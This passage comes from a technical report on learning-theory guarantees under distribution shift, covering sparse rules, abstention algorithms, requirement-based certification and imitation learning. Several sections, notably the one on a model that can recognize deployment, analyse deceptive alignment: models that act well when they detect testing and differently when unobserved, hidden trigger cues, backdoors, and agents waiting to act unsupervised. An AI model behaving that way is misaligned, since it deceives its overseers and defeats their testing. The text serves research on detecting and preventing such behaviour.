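In the pixel example, suppose the prior assigns 99% probability to the ordinary labels and 1% to the XOR labels. The best learner's average error on photos with yellow pixels is then 1%. With a 50:50 prior, the error is 50%, no better than guessing. More photos with red pixels would not change either number. Averaging therefore gives a less pessimistic answer, but outside the support that answer depends entirely on the prior.

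### How much overlap is enough?

The discrepancy subtracts one probability from another. Dividing them leads to a different guarantee, which is often easier to interpret. Define the weight ratio ρ as the smallest value of

$$\frac{\Pr_D[E]}{\Pr_{D'}[E]}$$

for any event $E$ whose probability in deployment is at least ε. If ρ is 0.1, everything that makes up at least a fraction ε of deployment occurs at least a tenth as often in training.

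Suppose that some hypothesis in a finite class is always right, and that training outputs one that fits all $n$ examples. A given hypothesis with an error of at least ε fits them all with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. A union bound over the class shows that

$$n = \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples are enough to keep the error below ε on the training distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ.

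If a hypothesis errs in deployment with probability at least ε, the weight ratio covers the event that it errs, so it errs in training with probability at least ρε. Keeping the error on the training distribution below ρε therefore keeps the deployment error below ε, and this takes 1/ρ times as many examples. For the earlier model of $10^6$ bits, with ε and δ both at 0.01, the numbers are as follows.

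| Weight ratio ρ | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69 million |
| 0.1 | 690 million |
| 0.001 | 69 billion |
| 0 | No number is enough |

A ratio of 0.001 could arise if prompts that suggest nobody is checking make up 0.001% of training and 1% of deployment. Developers would then need 69 billion training prompts to get as many of these prompts, about 690,000, as they would find in 69 million deployment prompts. So rare situations are not a fundamental obstacle, as long as developers can collect enough data.

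At ρ = 0, some event that matters in deployment never occurs in training, and the guarantee no longer holds unless the model may decline to answer. This is normal for a language model, because deployment prompts can mention dates too late to appear in its training data. If such prompts make up at least a fraction ε of deployment, ρ is 0 for that reason alone, even though the date usually doesn't affect the right answer. A useful theorem therefore has to exclude changes that don't affect the right answer.

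The guarantee also covers only events with probability of at least ε in deployment. If ε is 1%, the model could fail on every prompt that contains a certain trigger without violating the bound, as long as the trigger appears in only one prompt in a thousand.

### Rules that depend on few features

The theorems of Aaronson and colleagues leave out irrelevant changes by considering sparse rules, which depend on only $k$ of the $n$ available features. Let $f$ be the true rule and $h$ the learned one, both sparse, and let $A$ contain every feature that at least one of them uses. Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, the number of training examples needed is

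$$\frac{d + k\log n}{\varepsilon},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the rules on a fixed set of $k$ features. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, any sparse $h$ that fits all the examples has an error of at most ε on every deployment distribution that matches the training distribution on $A$. All the other features can change in any way whatsoever.

The $k \log n$ term appears because we don't know in advance which $k$ of the $n$ features matter, and there are at most $n^k$ ways to choose them. With a million features and $k = 10$, the term is $10 \ln 10^6$, about 138. Doubling the number of features adds only about 7.

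The classical theorem ensures that $h$ and $f$ disagree with probability at most ε under the training distribution. Whether they disagree on an input depends only on its features in $A$. If those features have the same distribution in deployment, the probability of disagreement is also the same.

The set $A$ has to include the features that the learned rule uses, not just those that the true rule uses. In the XOR example, the true rule uses only the animal, and the proportion of cats and dogs may be the same in deployment as in training. But the rival rule also uses the pixel, so it is always wrong once the pixel turns yellow. Two rules that fit the same training data can therefore be safe on different sets of deployment distributions.

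The joint distribution of the features in $A$ also has to match. Suppose for simplicity that in CoinRun the coin and the end of the level are each equally likely to be on the left or the right. In training they are always on the same side, and in deployment their positions are independent. Each feature on its own has the same distribution in both, but an agent that runs to the end of the level misses the coin half the time in deployment.

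The theorem doesn't require an exact match. Aaronson and colleagues combine it with the weight ratio, calculated only for events that involve features in $A$. If that ratio is at least $r$, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/r$. For a network that ignores the pixel, the ratio is 1 if the animals are equally common in both settings, even though the ratio for whole photos is 0. This improves on the discrepancy bound, which is the same for both networks.

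### Other directions and imperfect rules

Whether a rule is sparse depends on the input features. A rule about the average brightness of a photo uses every pixel, although it needs only one number. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the result to rules of the form $f(x) = g(Wx)$, where $W$ reduces the $n$ inputs to $k$ weighted sums, as the first layer of a neural network does. $A$ is now the space spanned by the weighted sums that the two rules use, and the distributions need to match only after projection onto that space.

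This makes the result the same under any linear change of coordinates. It does not fully answer Goodman, because redescribing a photo by $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ isn't a linear change.

It also requires much more training data. Some classes of this form have an infinite VC dimension even when $k = 1$ and $g$ is a single fixed function, such as the paper's example of a square wave that alternates between 0 and 1. A careful choice of direction for the weighted sum can make the wave produce any desired labels on an arbitrarily long list of points. The researchers therefore restrict $g$ to combinations of a limited number of polynomial conditions, which still covers many neural networks. The VC dimension is then finite, but its bound includes a term $kn$. With a million inputs and $k = 10$, that term is 10 million, compared with 138 for $k\log n$.

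A further theorem drops the assumption that some rule is always right. Let opt be the lowest training error in the class. A learned rule with the lowest error on the sample then satisfies

$$L_{D'}(h) \le \frac{\text{opt} + \lambda}{r} + \varepsilon,$$

where λ is the same joint error as before, and $A$ now includes the features of the best joint rule. Dividing by $r$ makes small errors expensive. If opt is 0.01, λ is 0.03 and $r$ is 0.1, the bound is 0.4 plus ε. The proof needs λ because it again compares the learned rule with one that does well in both settings, so developers are left with a quantity they cannot measure.

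### Predicting incomes in Texas

Aaronson and colleagues illustrated the idea with US census data from 2024. They trained a linear classifier on 80% of a sample of 81,451 Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested it on the remaining Californians and on 58,797 Texans. The data had 711 columns, of which only 287 came from the features researchers normally use for this task. A penalty on the weights set many of them to zero, and a stronger penalty left fewer features in use. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for people above and below the threshold.

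| Features used (average of five runs) | New Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Increasing the number of features from 102 to 702 hardly changes accuracy on new Californians but lowers accuracy on Texans by more than nine points. A held-out test in California would give no reason to prefer the sparser model.

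The experiment is suggestive but doesn't test the theorem. In both states, the sparsest model does worse than the one with 102 features, so fewer features are not always better. The theorem concerns the joint distribution, but the researchers measured each feature's shift separately. They also don't know which features the true rule uses, and they describe the result as an association. Part of the decline may come from categories that occur only in California, since those columns are zero for every Texan. That would fit the theory, but that kind of shift is rather extreme.

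### A model that can recognize deployment

In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson argues that theorems about prompts unlike those in training matter for alignment. Any model that a reputable company releases will presumably have said in testing that it wants to be helpful and honest. It might continue to act that way after deployment, or it might have said so only because it recognized the test, a possibility known as deceptive alignment. Aaronson asks how anyone could tell the two cases apart without such theorems.

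His own theorem gives no guarantee for a deceptive model. Let $c$ be a cue that is 0 in training and 1 in deployment. The intended rule ignores $c$. A deceptive model follows the intended rule when $c = 0$ and does something else when $c = 1$. The model therefore uses $c$, so $A$ must include $c$. The two distributions then have no overlap on $A$, and $r$ is 0. For an honest model that ignores $c$, the theorem may still give a full guarantee.

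Sparsity doesn't exclude the deceptive model either. With a million features to choose from, letting the rule use eleven instead of ten raises $k\log n$ from about 138 to about 152, so a theorem that covers the honest model also covers the deceptive one with only slightly more data. A training process that always chose the rule with the fewest features would avoid the cue, but nobody has shown that training large networks does this.

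The guarantee therefore depends on which features the model uses, which developers would have to find out. They can test whether it uses a single pixel by changing that pixel and running the network again. Testing whether it uses a feature like "nobody is checking" is much harder, because a model could infer this from many small details, such as a file name, the date or the way a request is phrased. Interpretability researchers try to identify the features that networks compute internally, but failing to find a cue is weak evidence that there isn't one. The 2022 result on undetectable backdoors suggests that the search can be hopeless if a malicious trainer hid the cue, although Aaronson says other researchers have found technical issues with that paper.

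Developers could also put the cue into training. If they made 0.1% of training prompts look unmonitored and scored the model's behavior on them, the weight ratio for that cue would rise from 0 to 0.001, even if every deployment prompt looked unmonitored. Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels helped in the same way. But this works only if the simulated prompts contain the feature the model uses. If the model can tell simulated and real lack of supervision apart, the cue that lets it do so never varied in training.

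Even so, the theorem makes the problem more manageable. Training data needs to match deployment only on the features that determine the model's behavior, not in every respect, which would be impossible. Those features give interpretability research a fairly precise target.

### Training in several environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a different approach, which tries to remove unreliable features without identifying them first. The developer divides the training data into several environments, such as photos from different hospitals. The method then looks for a representation of the inputs on which the same classifier is the best in every environment.

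Their main example uses handwritten digits, which a network must sort into low (0–4) and high (5–9). The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, so shape alone could predict at most 75% of them. They also colored the digits so that color predicted the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. Shape is equally informative in both environments, but a classifier based on color should be more confident in the first than in the second, so no single color classifier is best in both. In the test environment, color agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training reached 17.1% accuracy there, and invariant risk minimization reached 66.9%.

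Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that, in a linear model, invariant risk minimization can fail unless there are more environments than dimensions in which unreliable features vary. With two environments and a hundred such dimensions, a solution that relies on unreliable features can satisfy the method's condition and achieve a lower training loss than one that doesn't. For nonlinear networks, they constructed a predictor that looks almost perfectly invariant on inputs typical of training but relies on unreliable features for inputs sufficiently far from them. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well on standard image benchmarks as methods designed for new environments.

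Deceptive alignment is a more basic problem for the method, which can discard a cue only if that cue's relation to the correct answer varies between training environments. A cue that distinguishes training from deployment has the same value in every training environment, so adding more environments would not help.

### Accuracy on the line

These theorems don't explain why accuracy under distribution shift is often quite predictable in practice. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of many image classifiers on ordinary test images with their accuracy on shifted datasets, such as newly collected photos of the same kinds of objects. When both accuracies were rescaled and plotted against each other, the models often lay close to a straight line, even when they differed in architecture, amount of training data and length of training. A developer who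 knows the line can use a new model's accuracy on ordinary test images to predict its accuracy under the shift.

Fitting the line normally requires labels for the shifted data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a partial workaround. Where accuracies follow a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree with each other tend to follow nearly the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels. This helps with the lack of labels that made λ unmeasurable, but only for shifts where the pattern holds.

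Accuracy on the original distribution does not always predict accuracy on a shifted one. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations between the two for some artificial image corruptions and for tissue slides from different hospitals. Models trained on different data can also fall far from the usual linear trend. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from captioned images, with a standard classifier. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard set of photos, but on sketches of the same kinds of objects CLIP scored 60.2% and the classifier 25.2%. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found real datasets on which models that did better on ordinary tests did worse under the shift.

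The BERT runs are another exception because they scored nearly the same on ordinary examples but very differently on the HANS pairs where shortcuts fail. The line seems most reliable when a shift makes the same task harder, and least reliable when the shifted data separates two rules that the training data did not.

The regularity therefore helps predict average accuracy on a familiar kind of shift, but researchers cannot reliably tell in advance which new shifts it will cover. To apply it to deception, a developer would need earlier models whose rates of deception while unobserved were already known, and some reason to think that the next model's deception had the same causes.

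## Can the guarantee be restated to cover new requirements or unfamiliar inputs?

The theorems so far concern a single loss and a model that must answer every input. Some researchers have considered other setups, in which developers sample requirements as well as examples, let the model decline unfamiliar inputs, or keep the training data close to the data the model receives in deployment. Each setup guarantees something that the older bounds do not, but each also needs its own assumption.

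### Sampling requirements as well as examples

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes a framework called Aligned-PAC learning. Its main example is a driving model that learns by imitating people. On a wide road, people drift a little to the left or right, so a model can lower its average loss by predicting this drift better. Rare hazards hardly affect the average, so the model can lower its loss while becoming more likely to hit an obstacle.

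One approach replaces the single loss with a population of requirements. A requirement $t$ consists of a loss $\ell_t$, a distribution of examples $D_t$ and a threshold $\tau_t$. A model $f$ meets the requirement if its expected loss on $D_t$, written $r_t(f)$, is at most $\tau_t$. For a driving model, one requirement might limit the imitation loss on ordinary roads, and another might limit the collision rate in hazardous situations. Developers train the model on requirements drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{T}$ over the population, and they want it to meet new requirements drawn from $\mathcal{T}$ too.

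This solves part of the problem with averages. Doing very well on one requirement cannot make up for failing another, and developers can give a hazard as much weight as they like, however rare it is on the road, though they can only do this for hazards they have thought of.

To measure how well success carries over, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define

$$R(f;\mathcal{Q}) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{Q}}\left[\max(r_t(f)-\tau_t,\,0)^2\right],$$

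which is the average squared amount by which the model exceeds its thresholds. The misalignment gap is $R(f;\mathcal{T})$ minus the same quantity for the training requirements. If it is large, success on the training requirements overstates success on the population. A small gap isn't enough by itself, because the model could be failing both equally.

Estimating the gap requires fresh requirements and fresh examples for each. The simplest method needs about $8\ln(4/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ fresh requirements to get within ε of the true gap. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is 4,794 requirements with 10 examples each, plus the same number of evaluations on the training requirements. But an error of 0.1 is large on this scale, since a model that misses every threshold by 0.3 has an $R$ of only 0.09. Detecting a model that misses every threshold by 0.05 would require ε = 0.0025, which means about 7.7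 million requirements.

A more elaborate method combines many rough measurements with a few precise ones. It reduces the total number of examples from order $1/\epsilon^3$ to order $1/\epsilon^2$, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this in general by more than a constant factor. The number of requirements stays at order $1/\epsilon^2$.

### A certificate from 922 requirements

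It is much cheaper to certify that few requirements fail badly. Fix the model, draw $n$ new requirements, and test each on $k$ fresh examples. Accept the model only if its average loss is within the threshold on all of them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show that it is enough to take

$$n = \left\lceil\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}\right\rceil, \qquad k = \left\lceil\frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2}\right\rceil.$$

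If the model exceeds its threshold by more than γ on more than a fraction ε of the population, it passes with probability at most δ. For γ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, this takes 922 requirements with 139 examples each, or 128,158 examples in all.

The proof uses only Hoeffding's inequality. If the model exceeds a requirement's threshold by more than 0.05, it passes a test on 139 examples with probability at most one half. If it exceeds the threshold by that much on more than 1% of requirements, it fails the test on each drawn requirement with probability at least 0.005. The chance that it passes all 922 tests is then at most $0.995^{922}$, which is just under 0.01. This bound doesn't depend on the model's size, because developers fix the model before they draw the requirements.

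A model that exactly meets its thresholds would probably fail this test, because chance would push some of the 922 averages above their thresholds. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a 99% chance of passing only if the model beats every threshold by about 0.2, although a model with zero loss always passes.

A certified model could also still leak customer records in 5% of cases, even if a requirement forbids such leaks and has a threshold of 0. A tighter bound is available when all thresholds are 0 and the loss is 0 or 1, because a model with a leak rate above γ shows no leaks in $k$ examples with probability at most $(1-\gamma)^k$. Lowering γ to 3 in 100,000 then takes 23,105 examples per requirement, or about 21 million in total, which automated tests could conceivably run.

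The 1% of requirements that may fail badly is harder to accept. Suppose that "do not deceive operators when unobserved" is one of 1,000 equally weighted requirements. A certified model could violate it completely, and there is a 40% chance that the 922 draws do not include it. Developers could test that requirement separately if they already know that it is the important one.

### Training on every requirement at once

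Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe a training method, proxy-boosting, that repeats three steps:

1. Train a model on a weighted mixture of the training requirements.
2. Use fresh examples to measure $v$, the model's loss on each requirement minus the threshold.
3. Multiply each requirement's weight by $e^{\eta v}$, where η is a fixed step size, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.

If the models keep failing a requirement, it gets more weight in later rounds. The result is a collection of models, and the system picks one at random for each use.

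With high probability, this collection meets every training requirement when measured by true expected loss. The theorem assumes that a single model meets almost every requirement with some slack, and that each round of training finds a nearly optimal model for that round's weights. If each round's model must beat the weighted average of the thresholds by a margin ρ, the theorem requires $32\ln((n+1)/\delta)/\rho^2$ rounds. For 100 requirements, ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is 29,505 rounds, each with its own training run.

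The guarantee covers the average over the collection, not each model in it. If one model in a hundred always lied to its operators, the collection could still meet a requirement that tolerates lies in 5% of cases.

### Requirements outside the population

The proxy-boosting theorem covers only the training requirements, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not settle when learning extends to new ones. They note that a union bound works for a finite hypothesis class if the expected losses are known exactly. This bound has the same form as the finite-class bound above, with requirements in place of examples. The earlier model of $10^6$ bits would then need $10^8$ training requirements for a gap of 0.059, which is more than most organizations could write.

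Even a complete answer would hold only relative to $\mathcal{T}$. The earlier proof about inputs outside the support also works for requirements. A requirement with probability zero under $\mathcal{T}$ doesn't affect a model's rate of violations, so two models can have the same rate even if one meets that requirement and the other violates it. Unfamiliar inputs also remain a problem, because if no $D_t$ contains a yellow pixel, the XOR classifier meets every requirement that the intended classifier meets.

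Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that all their guarantees depend on how well the population of requirements represents what people intend. A population can be large but incomplete if many of its requirements are near-duplicates. They suggest that an AI agent could generate requirements and search for missing ones, but warn that the generator and the learner may share blind spots. The framework does give developers a useful rule, which is to hold back whole requirements for testing, not only examples.

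### Declining unfamiliar inputs

A model that may answer "I don't know" can have a guarantee on inputs that it never saw in training. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove one for arbitrary deployment distributions. Their algorithm, Rejectron, uses $n$ labeled training examples and $n$ unlabeled deployment inputs:

1. Train a classifier $h$ on the labeled examples.
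2. Search for another classifier in the class that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples but disagrees on more than a fraction ε of the deployment inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 2 until no such classifier remains.

The theorem assumes that the true rule belongs to a class of VC dimension $d$ and stays the same in deployment. With probability at least $1-\delta$, if Rejectron runs with ε set to

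$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n},$$

then it wrongly answers at most a fraction $2\epsilon^*$ of new deployment inputs and rejects at most a fraction $\epsilon^*$ of new training inputs. For $d = 10$, a million examples of each kind and δ = 0.01, the limits are 6.8% and 3.4%.

The first limit holds because the true rule agrees with $h$ on every training example. If $h$ were wrong on many accepted deployment inputs, the true rule would be a classifier of the kind that step 2 looks for, and the algorithm could not have stopped. The second limit holds because Rejectron never rejects a training example. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the deployment inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. This keeps the rejection rule simple enough that it rarely rejects new inputs from the training distribution either.

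In exchange for this guarantee, the algorithm may reject deployment inputs, and the limit on how many depends on how much the training and deployment distributions differ. The rejected share is at most $\epsilon^*$ plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the two distributions. If the distributions do not overlap, the distance is 1 and the algorithm may reject everything.

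This happens in the pixel example if every deployment photo has a yellow pixel. The intended classifier and the XOR rival agree on all the training photos and disagree on all the deployment photos, so Rejectron declines every deployment photo. Declining is reasonable when the data do not settle which classifier is right, but Rejectron does so even if the learner's inductive bias would have selected the right one. If an assistant's honesty might depend on a cue found only in training, the guarantee would likewise protect operators by preventing the assistant from answering.

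The guarantee needs the unlabeled deployment inputs because, without them, an adversary who found a single mistake could repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a lung-scan classifier trained on scans made before COVID-19. Each new scan might look normal by itself, but a dense cluster of similar scans is suspicious. A version of their guarantee also covers test inputs chosen by an adversary who knows the classifier.

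Abstention needs more data than ordinary learning. The sum of errors and rejections provably cannot, in general, shrink faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$, whereas the error in ordinary learning shrinks at roughly $d/n$. With a VC dimension of a million, even 100 billion examples of each kind give an $\epsilon^*$ of about 0.046. The limits are worse if no classifier is perfect. If the best one errs at a rate $\eta$ in both settings, no method can guarantee errors and rejections below order $\sqrt{\eta}$, which is 0.1 for an $\eta$ of 0.01, ignoring constants. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) sets separate limits on errors and rejections, which suits applications where one matters much more than the other.

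### Accepting or rejecting a whole deployment

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) study a learner that receives labeled training examples and unlabeled deployment inputs, then accepts or rejects the deployment distribution as a whole. If it accepts, its classifier must have a low error rate in deployment, whatever the deployment distribution is. If the inputs have the same distribution in training and deployment, it must accept with high probability.

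One of their tests checks whether each feature, and each product of up to $k$ features, has nearly the same average in training and deployment. If so, the learner fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the answer. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the averages of such products. If these match, a small average difference in training remains small in deployment. The method works for rules that lie between two low-degree polynomials that are close on average. With 1,000 features and products of up to four, the test has to compare about 42 billion averages.

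When no rule is right in both settings, the guaranteed error includes a multiple of λ, the joint error from the domain adaptation bound. Klivans and colleagues prove that this term is unavoidable.

Their efficient algorithms cover simple rules, such as halfspaces and decision trees, and assume training distributions with a convenient mathematical form. For some other classes, certifying performance under a shift is far harder than ordinary learning. Ignoring constants in the exponents, known algorithms can learn convex sets in $d$ dimensions in time that grows roughly like $2^{\sqrt d}$, but any algorithm that also certifies performance under a shift needs time that grows like $2^{d}$. For $d = 100$, $2^{\sqrt d}$ is about a thousand and $2^{d}$ is about $10^{30}$.

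*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks. For a standard type of network with one hidden layer, the running time is polynomial if the training inputs are bounded and satisfy a further technical condition. But for general networks with smooth enough activations, the paper's upper bound on running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of layers. Large language models have dozens of layers, so these results do not yet help with them.

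A learner can also satisfy both conditions while rejecting harmless changes, such as new dates in the prompts, because it only has to accept when the new inputs have exactly the same distribution as the training inputs.

### Stopping partway through a task

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to imitation learning, for agents that take a sequence of actions and need to decide when to stop. The agent learns from an expert's demonstrations in a training environment. It also has recordings of the expert in the deployment environment, which show the situations but not the expert's actions.

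The agent follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and compares it at every step with a small set of others that also fit, called validators. It stops as soon as any validator would act differently. A small set is enough because of a symmetry argument. If 99 validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same distribution over policies, the challenger has at most a 1% chance of being the only one to disagree first. Goel and colleagues use a game-theoretic argument to turn this into a guarantee against every policy that fits the demonstrations, including the expert's own. The number of validators doesn't depend on the length of the task or the number of possible policies.

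Under the guarantee's assumptions, the agent rarely stops in the training environment, and in deployment its expected cost before stopping is close to the expert's. The guarantee does not cover what happens after the agent stops. A car can usually pull over, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database may leave it unusable.

A more general proposal is to train agents to notice unfamiliar situations and then wait, take a harmless action or ask a person for help. This would require much less human attention than supervising every step. The hard part is noticing, because an unfamiliar situation can look ordinary. In CoinRun, moving the coin produces an image made entirely of familiar objects, so a detector of strange images might miss the change. An agent that was waiting for a chance to act unsupervised would also have no reason to report it.

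### Broadening the training set

Developers can also try to prevent unfamiliar situations by training on more varied ones. If a rule depends on only a few features, the training data only has to cover combinations of a few features at a time, not all $2^{1000}$ combinations of 1,000 features with two values each. If developers set all 1,000 features independently at random in every training example, a union bound shows that 192 examples contain every combination of values for every set of three features, with 99% probability. For sets of ten features, about 67,000 examples are enough.

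This may be why moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels helped so much. The calculation assumes that developers can list the features and vary them independently, which they can do in a video game but not for everything a language model might infer from a prompt.

The earlier difficulty with simulating a lack of supervision also applies here, because a model may learn to recognize artificial scenarios. Broadening is still worthwhile for situations that developers can simulate well, because each one they add is one fewer that depends on extrapolation.

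### Online learning and regret

Another option is to retrain continually as deployment changes. Online learning theory studies this without assuming any distribution at all. In each round, the learner chooses a model, an input arrives, possibly from an adversary, and the learner then finds out the loss of every model. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight:

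$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(f_t) - \min_{f\in H}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(f).$$

The simplest result assumes a finite class $H$ of models, one of which is always right. The learner answers by majority vote among the remaining models, then discards every model that was wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining models, so the learner makes at most $\log_2|H|$ mistakes. For models of $10^6$ bits, that is at most a million mistakes over any number of inputs, however the inputs change.

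If no model is always right, the learner can reduce a model's weight after each loss instead of discarding it, and pick models at random according to their weights. Proxy-boosting uses the same kind of update. For losses between 0 and 1 and the best step size, the expected regret is at most $\sqrt{T\ln|H|/2}$. Dividing by $T$ gives $\sqrt{\ln|H|/(2T)}$ per round, which is the gap in the finite-class bound with the δ term dropped and examples replaced by rounds. For $10^6$ bits and $10^8$ rounds it is again 0.059. Continual learning therefore achieves nearly the same average as the classical theory, but without assuming that the data are i.i.d.

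But this guarantee holds only because the learner finds out what it did wrong. A deception that nobody detects would never count as a loss. The bound also limits the number of mistakes but not their timing or severity, so high-stakes errors remain a problem. Developers also can't assume that the benefits of retraining last, as the yearly retraining experiment in the section on further training shows.

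### Imitation without a second chance

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, address severity more directly. They point out that earlier theorems on imitation, including the one behind DAgger, assume the environment restarts, as if a driving agent got a new car after every crash. Their imitator has only one continuous run, but it can hand any decision to a human demonstrator.

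The imitator starts with a countable list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it considers only the models with the highest weights. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks for help with the leftover probability. For example, if one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator takes the first action with probability 0.6, takes the second with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.1.

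Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true model, and let α determine how small a weight a model can have and still count. With probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, the true model is always among those considered. Let $\theta_t$ be the probability of asking for help at step $t$, and $|A|$ the number of possible actions. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

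Since the sum is finite, requests for help become rarer over time.

As long as the true model is on the list, the imitator never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Asking for help adds at most the demonstrator's probability again. Each step therefore at most doubles the probability of any sequence of events relative to the demonstrator, and a sequence the demonstrator would never cause keeps a probability of zero. Over 1,000 steps, this gives a useful limit only for events with a probability below about $10^{-301}$ under the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues prove a bound that grows more slowly over very long periods. It also goes to zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator does, but only at the rate of a power of a logarithm.

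Unlike a regret bound, this guarantee applies to particular events and does not need a maximum loss. Cohen and colleagues argue that an increase in the probability of a bad outcome from one in a billion to 1% should worry us much more than an increase from 1% to 2%, since people tend to keep the worst outcomes extremely unlikely. A limit on average loss treats the two increases almost identically.

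The theorem's constants are far too large for practical use, although the method may do much better. In a simulation with about half a million possible models, the imitator recommended restaurants to clients who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. With equal prior weights, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubed probabilities for this simulation is about $2\times10^{50}$.

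Cohen and colleagues identify two main weaknesses. Developers have to choose α without knowing $w$, and the true demonstrator has to be on the list of models. They concede that the second condition is unrealistic in many settings, since no computational model will match a person exactly.

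## In which cases can theory predict behavior outside the training data?

Most of the guarantees so far had to cover every function that fits the training data, but training produces only one such function. In a few restricted settings, theorists know which one, so they can calculate its outputs on inputs unlike any in training.

### One training example and two weights

The simplest case is a model with two weights, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and one training example, $x = (1, 0)$ with the correct output $y = 1$. The loss is half the squared error, $(w_1 - 1)^2/2$. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, which is $w_1 - 1$ for the first weight and 0 for the second. The second weight therefore never changes, and training that starts from $(0, b)$ ends at $(1, b)$, where the loss is zero.

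For the new input $(1, 1)$, the trained model predicts $1 + b$. This is $1$ if $b = 0$ and $-2$ if $b = -3$. The training example contains no information about the second direction, so which of these the model predicts depends only on its starting point.

The same is true of linear models with any number of weights. Gradient descent only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so it never changes any part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to all of those inputs. If the training inputs span every direction, there is no such part, and the data determine the function. Otherwise, a prediction requires knowing the starting weights and the exact algorithm. For example, weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each step and would gradually erase $b$.

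Very wide neural networks behave much like linear models during training, because each weight has to move only slightly. A function called the neural tangent kernel, $\Theta(x, x')$, measures how much a small training step on $x'$ changes the output at $x$. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, give the standard formula for the trained network. With one training example $(x', y)$ and starting function $f_0$, it is

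$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \frac{\Theta(x,x')}{\Theta(x',x')}\left[y - f_0(x')\right].$$

For the model with two weights, $\Theta(x, x')$ is the dot product of $x$ and $x'$, and the formula again gives $b + 1$ at $(1, 1)$.

### ReLU networks far from the data

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that networks of these units become linear along any straight line from the origin. The slope comes within ε of a fixed value at a distance of order 1/ε. The theorem assumes a two-layer network of infinite width, a squared loss, a particular scale of random starting weights and infinitely small training steps.

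The proof works because a unit's constant term matters less as the input grows. Far from the origin, the input's direction almost entirely determines which units are on, and the output is linear as long as no unit switches on or off. An infinitely wide network always has some units left to switch, but their effect on the slope shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance from the origin.

Experiments with networks of various depths and widths showed the same pattern, often starting close to the training data. When Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, the lines always explained more than 99% of the variance, so the networks could not extrapolate quadratic, cosine or square-root functions. For example, a network that learned $y = x^2$ between −1 and 1 and then continued with the slope of 2 at the edge would predict 19 at $x = 10$ instead of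 100.

If the correct function is itself linear, these ReLU networks provably learn it everywhere, but only if the training data cover every direction from the origin. The linear model requires less coverage, since ReLU units respond differently to $x$ and $-x$. The networks extrapolated much worse when one input dimension had a fixed value in training. Xu and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations do harm in a similar way, because some combinations of features are missing from the training data, as when a set of photos shows camels only in deserts.

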